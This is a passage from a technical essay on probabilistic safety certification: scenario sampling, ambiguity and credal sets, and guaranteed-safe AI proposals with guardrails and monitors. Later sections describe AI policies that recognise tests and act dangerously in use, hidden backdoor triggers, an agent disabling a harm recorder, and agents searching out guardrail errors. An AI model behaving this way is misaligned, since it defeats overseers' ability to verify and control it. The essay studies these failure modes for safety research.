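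At most a million models can have a weight of 10^-6 or more. An engineer who can list them all can test each one, which removes the risk of an unlucky draw. Sampling is useful when models are easy to draw but hard to list in order of weight, for example when a program assembles them from random parts.

Real observations can greatly reduce the number of tests, because Bayes' rule tends to move weight towards the true model. If its weight reaches 0.1, 132 sampled models are enough. Early observations may lower the weight instead. But if the data come from the true model, the probability that its weight ever falls below a thousandth of its starting value is at most one in a thousand, by Ville's inequality.

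The models in an infinite list cannot all have the same weight, because the weights must add up to 1. Some models must have a very small weight w, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/w. Some AI safety proposals rely on mixtures of this kind.

### Sampling trajectories instead of models

So far, each test has determined whether the design is safe in a whole model. Badings and colleagues can do this with a probabilistic model checker, software that computes the probability of success in a given model. Many other models can only be simulated. In that case, the engineer can draw a model according to its weight, run the policy in it once, and treat the resulting trajectory as the scenario.

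P is now the distribution of trajectories from the mixture, and Q is the distribution of trajectories in the true model. V_Q can take any value between 0 and 1, so ε is again an accepted frequency of failures. The mixture includes the true model with weight w, so every event is at most 1/w times as probable under Q as under P. Setting M = 1/w makes the adjusted risk level ε/M equal to εw.

With ε = 0.01 and w = 10^-6, the engineer must certify a risk of 10^-8, which takes about 1.38 billion trajectories without a failure. About 1,382 of them will come from the true model, close to the 1,375 tests the engineer would need if they knew which model was true. Sampling 13.8 million whole models and running 1,375 simulations in each would take about 19 billion runs.

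The density ratio is the right measure here. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true model from the mixture can be as high as ln(1/w), or 13.8. A Kullback-Leibler set with that radius would require an adjusted level of about 10^-602.

The policy also has to be safe in models that are false. If it always fails in one far-fetched model with a weight of one in a thousand, about 1.4 million of the trajectories will end in failure. The engineer can delete that model and keep the other results, but the guarantee then assumes that the deleted model is false.

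### The best distribution to sample from

When there are finitely many possible scenarios and candidate distributions, Madhusudanarao and Singh find the sampling distribution P that minimizes M. P gives each scenario a probability proportional to the largest probability that any candidate gives it, and M is the sum of these largest probabilities.

If M bounds the density ratio for every candidate, then M·P(j) is at least the largest probability that any candidate gives to scenario j. Adding over all scenarios shows that M is at least the sum of these largest probabilities, and the proportional distribution reaches this minimum.

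Suppose three models give different frequencies for road conditions but are otherwise identical:

| Road | Model A | Model B | Model C | Largest value | Best sampling distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.621 |
| Wet | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.241 |
| Icy | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.138 |

The largest values add up to M = 1.45. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6, testing a frozen policy requires 1,997 journeys. If the engineer instead mixed the three models equally, ice would have probability 0.09, compared with 0.20 in model C, so M would be 0.20/0.09 ≈ 2.22 and the test would require 3,064 journeys. Both tests also cover any blend of the three models, because the risk under a blend is a weighted average of the risks under the three models.

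The saving comes from the overlap between the models. If each candidate is a different single world, every largest value is 1 and M equals the number of worlds. It is then best to sample all the worlds equally often.

### One prior or a set of them

Ignorance about the true model is not enough to justify a particular probability distribution over the possible models. Suppose an engineer knows only that a road's friction is between 0.4 and 1.0. A uniform distribution over friction gives a probability of one sixth that friction is below 0.5. But braking distance is proportional to 1/friction, and the engineer knows just as little about braking distance. A uniform distribution over braking distance gives a probability of one third that friction is below 0.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the philosopher Jake Chandler used this kind of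 example to argue that no single distribution can properly express suspended judgement.

Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight and his 1921 work. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, link distributionally robust optimisation to this idea and to the theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in which a decision-maker holds several priors and judges each option by its lowest expected value under any of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also uses lowest expected values for planning, although its models add an offset term to the probabilities.

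The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed theories that represent ignorance with a set of distributions, called a credal set, which is usually closed and convex. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that one can learn from data by applying Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and keeping all the resulting posteriors.

An ambiguity set can represent ignorance in the same way. Its members are then alternative beliefs about the world, and the guarantee means that anyone whose belief is in the set gives failure a probability of at most ε. A divergence set that could never contain a single true model may easily contain another reasonable belief. In the friction example, the density of the belief that is uniform in braking distance is at most M = 2.5 times the density of the belief that is uniform in friction. Covering both beliefs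 takes 3,447 tests drawn from the uniform friction distribution. Sampling in proportion to the larger of the two densities reduces M to 1.23 and the number of tests to 1,686.

Supporters of credal sets argue that an exact probability can be more precise than the evidence justifies. A single prior may give heads a probability of one half both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses and for a coin that nobody has tossed. A credal set can use one half for the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

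People's choices sometimes reflect this difference. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". With a single prior, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. A set of priors can explain both choices, since the chance of winning is known exactly for the two preferred bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people suspect whoever offers a bet of having an advantage.

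Bayesians who insist on a single prior reply that sets of priors lead to bad decisions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines two bets offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Suppose someone's probability of rain is the range from 10 to 80 per cent. The lowest expected value is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B, so a person who judges each bet separately by that value refuses both. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would take at least one, and that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities requires this.

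Several philosophers disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler, and also Sahlin and Weirich, pointed to a rule for sets that does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in a correction. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule may permit refusing both bets, and they object that the rule Chandler favours has counterintuitive results in other problems.

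Elga's example gives engineers a good reason to apply the worst case to the whole plan. Taking both bets has a worst case of +$5, compared with zero for taking neither. A scenario test of a complete policy already works this way, because it uses the same distribution for all the policy's decisions. Certifying each part against its own worst distribution could lead an engineer to reject parts that are safe in combination.

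Another Bayesian reply is to use a hierarchical model, which puts a prior on the priors. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) objects that this brings back the difficulty of choosing an uninformative distribution, and that the resulting single distribution cannot show how much the engineer doesn't know.

In the road models, this choice can decide whether a policy is accepted. Suppose a policy fails on 10 per cent of icy journeys and never otherwise. Its risk is 0.2 per cent under model A, 0.5 per cent under B and 2 per cent under C. A Bayesian who gives the models equal weight gets an average of 0.9 per cent and accepts the policy at ε = 0.01. Someone who requires safety under every model rejects it, because if C is true the failure rate will be 2 per cent for as long as the policy is in use. Both people can use the equal mixture. If a policy's risk under the mixture is at most 0.45 per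 cent, which is 1 per cent divided by M = 2.22, its risk is at most 1 per cent under all three models.

A credal set can also be too large to learn from. If the priors for a hypothesis cover the whole range from 0 to 1, the posteriors still cover that range after ordinary evidence. Walley accepted this as a consequence of complete ignorance and recommended sets that express slightly less than complete ignorance. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* adopts the same compromise. For example, an engineer might require every prior to give each model on a short list a weight of at least 10^-6. The true model's lowest posterior weight would then reach 99 per cent only if the data were about 100 million times as probable under that model as under any of the others.

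## Whether any such set could contain the truth about an AI system's world

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on this kind of guarantee. They would certify an AI system against a mathematical model of the world in which it acts. The certificate applies to real use only if the model, together with any ambiguity set around it, contains the truth. That is easier to believe for a braking controller than for a system that writes software, advises patients or negotiates with people.

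### The guaranteed-safe proposals

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. A scenario bound could serve as the verifier, with the world model supplying P.

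Their definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overstate the possibilities. Containment is therefore part of the definition, so a system with a perfect proof but an incomplete world model does not qualify.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Trained black-box simulators are near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher still. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to express Knightian uncertainty as well as ordinary probabilities, but they do not specify how large the set of possibilities should be.

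*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if it might be too dangerous. The guardrail keeps a list of theories about the world, gives each a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If one theory on the list is true, even if nobody knows which, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability under any of them.

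Far-fetched theories would then block almost everything, so the guardrail ranks the theories by current weight and ignores the least plausible. It keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If the true theory starts with weight w and α is below βw, then with probability at least 1 − β the guardrail keeps it at every step, even when the data are not independent.

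With w = 10^-6 and β = 0.01, α must be below 10^-8. If the leading theory has half the total weight, up to 69 million theories may remain, and the guardrail has to find the most pessimistic one each time the agent acts. Bengio and colleagues list this search as an open problem.

The experiment tested the guardrail on an agent that chooses among ten actions up to 25 times and "dies" if a reward exceeds a limit. The guardrail started with 1,024 equally weighted theories about the rewards. With α near zero, it blocked almost every action, and with α near 1, the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all theories. A guarantee with 90 per cent confidence needs α below about 0.0001, where the guardrail is overcautious. The experimenters had deliberately included the true theory among the 1,024.

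For a real AI system, somebody has to supply a list of theories that includes the true one. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests weighting each theory in proportion to 2^−L, where L is the number of bits needed to write it down. Such a list would include a correct theory, or at least the best one that people could put together from existing ideas. The guarantee needs the correct theory, and the best human one may be wrong about the events that cause harm. Even a one-kilobyte theory would start with a weight of about 10^-2400, so the guarantee would depend on real observations to raise that weight.

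*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for a "Scientist AI" that approximates Bayesian probabilities and has no goals in the world. Bengio and his colleagues want to avoid training methods that could give an AI system goals nobody specified. LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, says the predictor is trained only to estimate probabilities. This training is relevant to whether the predictor reports its estimates honestly, but an honest predictor can still lack the true theory.

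The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a related public programme, Safeguarded AI, which published its original thesis in early 2024. In April, ARIA described a £59 million effort to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs, and to show how "gatekeeper" AI could limit the risks of other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). By November, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it had dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning, because frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably supply the same abilities.

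Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds general tools for modelling and proof, and applies them first to cybersecurity. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as other possible applications.

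### Variables missing from the model

All the distributions in an ambiguity set assign probabilities to the same collection of scenarios. If the real outcome depends on something that a scenario doesn't record, no distribution in the set describes the truth, however large its radius.

Suppose a scenario in the braking example records only friction, but real brakes also fade when they are hot. Whether the car stops on a road with friction 0.8 then depends on the brake temperature. Because the model has no variable for temperature, changing the probabilities of different road surfaces can't represent this failure.

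Dalrymple and colleagues mention real cases in which attackers broke into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a program may assume that a stored bit keeps its value until the program changes it, but that isn't always true in the hardware.

More data may not reveal that the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues note that if the data are independent and no theory on the list is true, the weight moves to the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in a million observations. Theory A puts the rate at once in a billion but is otherwise perfect. Theory B has the right rate for the fault but predicts an ordinary, normally distributed measurement with an error of 0.01 standard deviations in its mean. The relative entropy is about 0.000006 for A and 0.00005 for B. As data accumulate,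 Bayes' rule therefore moves the weight to A, even though its rate for the dangerous fault is a thousand times too low.

One remedy is to add a scenario called "anything else", with probability zero under P, and count it as a failure. A total variation radius of r, which must be smaller than ε, then allows unmodelled events in up to a fraction r of cases. For ε = 10^-5, about 300,000 uses without an unmodelled event would support a rate of such events below ε at 95 per cent confidence, provided that conditions stay the same and somebody would notice an unmodelled event.

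Another approach is to assume only that the unmodelled part of the world stays within a firm limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, since an accurate and understandable model of it may be impossible. If a car needs two seconds to stop and a pedestrian moves at no more than 3 metres per second, the car can treat everything within 6 metres of the pedestrian as occupied, and its engineers need no theory of why people step into the road. But the method needs a limit like walking speed, and there is no similar limit on what people might do after reading a message from an AI system.

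Sampling from a deliberately broad distribution is also useful, but only for quantities the engineers have thought to include.

### Distances that ignore consequences

A Wasserstein set contains distributions that are close in the model's coordinates, and small changes in those coordinates can have large effects. Suppose an AI agent makes payments by typing amounts, and the engineers measure the distance between two amounts by how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Then "100.00" and "10000" are only one character apart, although the second payment is a hundred times as large. If the engineers instead measure distance in pounds, the two payments are 9,900 apart.

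If a change of one unit in the model's coordinates never changes the consequences by more than L units, a radius of μ in the model corresponds to a radius of at most Lμ in consequences. Engineers can often find a useful L for positions, temperatures and forces. This is harder for program code or legal instructions, where one changed word can reverse the result.

Divergence sets avoid the problem because they don't use distances between scenarios, but most of them exclude any instruction that has zero probability under P.

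Two theories can predict identical data and still disagree about harm. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the recorder reports harm. Data can't distinguish the theories while the recorder works. If the agent disables it, the new data favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues propose making α small enough to keep both theories in the set for as long as the recorder has never failed. If tampering is harmful under the correct theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

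It would be better to measure distance by consequences from the start, as the safety margin does, but for an open-ended agent that requires a formula for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is vague, and that a convenient substitute may stop tracking it once an AI system optimises against the substitute.

### Policies that change their own environment

An engineer collects data under an old policy and deploys a new one, which may change the distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an automated car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, the test record no longer reflects the conditions the car will face. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create new situations simply by being used, so they advise assuming that the distribution will shift.

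The stronger form of robust guarantee allows for this, but the set must be large enough for whichever policy the optimiser selects. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) solves this for linear systems by letting the set's centre and radius depend on the policy.

The system moves according to x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, where x is the state, u the control input and w a random disturbance. The engineer has N recorded trajectories and estimates of the matrices A and B with known error bounds. Subtracting the predicted movement from the recorded movement gives approximate samples of the disturbances.

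For any candidate controller, the engineer applies these disturbances to the estimated model. The resulting trajectories form the centre of the ambiguity set. With the best value of an auxiliary parameter, the radius from Micheli and colleagues becomes

μ = g(eD + κ)/(1 − eg), provided eg < 1.

Here e is the larger of the two limits on model error, and g measures how strongly the controlled system amplifies disturbances. D is the average distance between the recorded trajectories and those predicted for the new controller, and κ covers the sampling error in the disturbances.

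With e = 0.01, g = 10, D = 2 and κ = 0.05, the radius is 0.78. If the new controller is the same as the old one, D is zero and the radius falls to 0.56. If g rises to 50 while D stays at 2, the radius rises to 7, and at g = 100 the formula gives no finite radius. Using this formula in an optimiser therefore penalises controllers that amplify disturbances or depart far from the recorded behaviour.

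Micheli and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the set contains the true distribution of trajectories. They limit the average of the constraint function over the worst fraction ε of trajectories, which also keeps the violation probability at or below ε.

The result requires a lot of data, because κ is a sampling error for whole trajectories of disturbances and shrinks as slowly as the theoretical Wasserstein radius does in high dimensions. Micheli and colleagues suggest that practitioners may tune κ by cross-validation, but then there is again no proof that the set contains the true distribution.

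The method also assumes that the disturbances do not respond to the controller. Wind pushing on a drone normally meets that condition, but customers, competitors and attackers do not. For them, an engineer would need a limit on how much their behaviour changes when the policy changes. A gradual rollout can help, because small policy changes may cause only small shifts in behaviour, and the engineer can collect new data after each change. It offers less protection against an opponent who waits for the full release before reacting.

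### Errors that build up over a horizon

Suppose that at every step, each possible next event is at most 1.01 times as probable in reality as in the simulator. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the density-ratio bound is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, for 1,000 steps and about 10^43 for 10,000 steps. Certifying a frozen policy at ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6 then takes about 29 million 1,000-step trajectories without a failure, compared with 1,375 if the simulator is exact.

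This calculation can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the simulator tosses a fair coin at each of 1,000 steps, while the real coin lands heads with probability 0.505. Only the trajectory with 1,000 heads is 21,000 times as probable in reality as in the simulator, and it practically never occurs. The average number of heads rises from 500 to 505, while chance alone typically changes the count by about 16.

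If the ratio always stays between 0.99 and 1.01, whatever happened earlier, a standard concentration inequality (Azuma-Hoeffding) gives a much better bound. With probability at least 0.999, a real trajectory is at most 3.4 times as probable in reality as in the simulator. After reserving 0.001 of the risk for the other trajectories, the engineer has to certify a risk of 0.009/3.4 under P, which takes about 5,200 trajectories.

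The lower limit of 0.99 is essential here, although a lower limit made no difference to the earlier one-step bounds. Suppose the simulator produces a fault in just under 1 per cent of steps, and the fault never happens in reality. In any single step, every event is at most 1.01 times as probable in reality as in the simulator. But only one simulated trajectory in 21,000 avoids the fault, so the engineer needs about 29 million trajectories.

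Wasserstein errors can grow in a similar way. Suppose the model's prediction for one step is always within distance μ₁ of the truth, and the controlled system multiplies the distance between two states by at most L at each step. Pairing the real and simulated states step by step shows that after T steps the distance is at most

μ₁(L^T − 1)/(L − 1) for L ≠ 1, and Tμ₁ for L = 1.

With an error of 1 millimetre per step and 1,000 steps, this comes to about 2.1 kilometres for L = 1.01, 1 metre for L = 1 and 1 centimetre for L = 0.9. A controller that keeps correcting deviations can therefore keep the total error small over many steps. Many physical controllers do this, but it is hard to see what would bring an open-ended project back towards its predicted course.

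Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler formula. If a world model has a probability of at most p of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, this lower bound is about 37 per cent for 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99 per cent for the same number of steps requires a p of about one in 100,000. Risk also accumulates in the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, where a guardrail that allowed a 10 per cent risk of death at every action would let the agent die in about 93 per cent of 25-step episodes.

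Pantazis and Chong treat each whole trajectory as one scenario, which avoids adding up the risks of separate steps. The engineer still needs a limit on how far the distribution of whole trajectories can shift. That shift is best measured on real, full-length trajectories.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes a new verification. For a period of 100 steps, the simple density-ratio bound is only 2.7 and the test takes about 3,700 trajectories. The risks of successive periods still add up, so keeping the total over ten periods at 0.01 requires a risk of at most 0.001 in each period, which takes about 37,000 short trajectories.

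### Policies that behave differently in tests

The robust bounds compare the probability of one event, the failure of the policy, under P and under Q. A policy that can recognise a test may behave safely during the test and dangerously in use. The set of scenarios in which it fails then differs between testing and use, so a small distance between P and Q no longer bounds the probability of failure in use.

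Suppose the simulator reproduces road conditions perfectly, but an AI driver recognises the simulator by a slight delay in the images. The driver could pass every test and still fail on 5 per cent of real journeys. The engineer can make the mathematics valid again by including the delay in the description of a scenario. But the real value of the delay then has probability zero under P, so M is infinite and the total variation distance is 1.

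Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for any testing method to rule out a system that subverts its evaluation. They also point out that someone could give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. Removing the known differences between tests and use helps, but the engineer must then be confident that no others remain.

A proof that covers every possible input avoids the problem, since it includes the inputs that reveal to the agent that it is being tested. A guardrail can also help by checking the action the agent proposes in the real situation, so the agent's earlier behaviour no longer matters.

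The guardrail then has to withstand the agent's search for actions. If it wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000, an agent that looks through 100,000 dangerous actions will find about ten that it can take. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit such errors.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Critics of formal guarantees object that the real world is too complicated, and sometimes too chaotic, to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee where knowledge is poor. This is correct, but when ε is small, even modest uncertainty can leave no useful guarantee.

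The second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a planner can correct its mistakes as it goes and choose plans that don't depend on what it doesn't understand. A safety certificate has to cover rare events, including unintended ones. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't inspect.

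They also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful, but it doesn't make them true. Critics of Scientist AI also object that it may arrive too late, because frontier systems improve so quickly and cost so much to match.

The usual measurements of how far learned world models are from reality do not give a radius. They report a model's average error in predicting the next observation, which covers only one step under the policy that produced the data. The radius has to cover whole trajectories under a new policy, and the example with L = 1.01 shows how much larger the error can be in that case.

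Micheli and colleagues derive a proven radius from limits on model error, for a linear system with a fully measured state. Campi and colleagues set the size of their neighbourhoods using measured differences, but only between one real flight and another. None of the guaranteed-safe proposals gives a measured radius for a learned model of an open-ended environment.

### Monitors, fallbacks and stated assumptions

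If engineers can't show that the set contains all real situations, they can restrict the system to situations that resemble the model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the world model's assumptions while the system runs, and a backup controller that takes over if an assumption fails. The backup needs its own certificate under weaker assumptions, because some fallbacks, such as switching off the controller of a moving car, are unsafe.

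Suppose 5 per cent of journeys meet ice, on which the main controller always fails. A monitor detects the ice on 99 per cent of these journeys and switches to a backup, which slows the car early and fails once in 1,000 times. The risk from ice falls from 5 per cent to 0.055 per cent, nearly all of it from ice that the monitor misses. For the rest of the certificate, the ambiguity set only has to contain the distribution of journeys without ice.

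The engineers in this example knew about ice. A monitor can catch something they hadn't thought of by comparing each new observation with the model's predictions, and Ammann also includes this kind of monitoring in the ARIA programme. The comparison works if the unexpected event shows up in the observations before it causes harm. A slow change in a chemical plant may leave hours to respond, while an AI agent can send a damaging message in a second.

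If no evidence supports the radius, the certificate should state it as an assumption. Pantazis and Chong describe their neighbourhood radius R as either an estimate or a choice that expresses how far the designer trusts the data. A conditional certificate is mathematically valid even if its assumption is false, and a regulator can challenge the assumption without repeating the proof.

### Where containment is believable

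The table ranks some domains by how believable the case for containment is, from most to least. Most come from lists by Dalrymple and colleagues or the ARIA programme. The order is a judgement based on the difficulties above, since nobody has measured it.

| Domain | Why the truth might lie in the set | What could put it outside |
|---|---|---|
| An enclosed industrial machine | Known physics, measured noise, many similar runs | Wear, sensor faults |
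| Verified network software, such as a firewall | People wrote the rules it runs on | Hardware faults, attacks through unmodelled channels |
| Running a power grid | Known physics, long records | Extreme weather, reactions of buyers and sellers |
| An automated car on selected roads | Broad simulation, monitor and fallback | Unfamiliar objects, other drivers adapting |
| A household robot | Limits on speed and force | The variety of homes and people |
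| Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Records of known pathogens | Unknown biology, customers trying to evade the check |
| Altering the climate | Known physics | One planet, no repeated trials, long horizon |
| An open-ended agent with internet access | Limits on its permissions | All five difficulties at once |

A world model is about as believable in the first domain as in the second. A machine's physics may be less exact than the rules of a program, but a machine in a locked building faces fewer attackers than a firewall does. Some evidence suggests that software guarantees hold in practice. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA now focuses on cybersecurity because progress there is faster and the need is urgent, but cybersecurity is also one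 of the domains where a world model is easiest to believe.

For the systems below the automated car, the case depends increasingly on facts that nobody can derive from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that even a perfect physical model would not show whether a molecule is toxic without detailed information about human cells. Climate intervention has good physical models but only one real system, so the argument about a single unknown world applies to it.

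A more realistic plan for the open-ended agent is to certify the equipment around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Similarly, a verified payment system could stop an agent from spending more than £100 a day. The engineers would not need to predict what the agent will try to buy, but the guarantee would cover only spending through that system.
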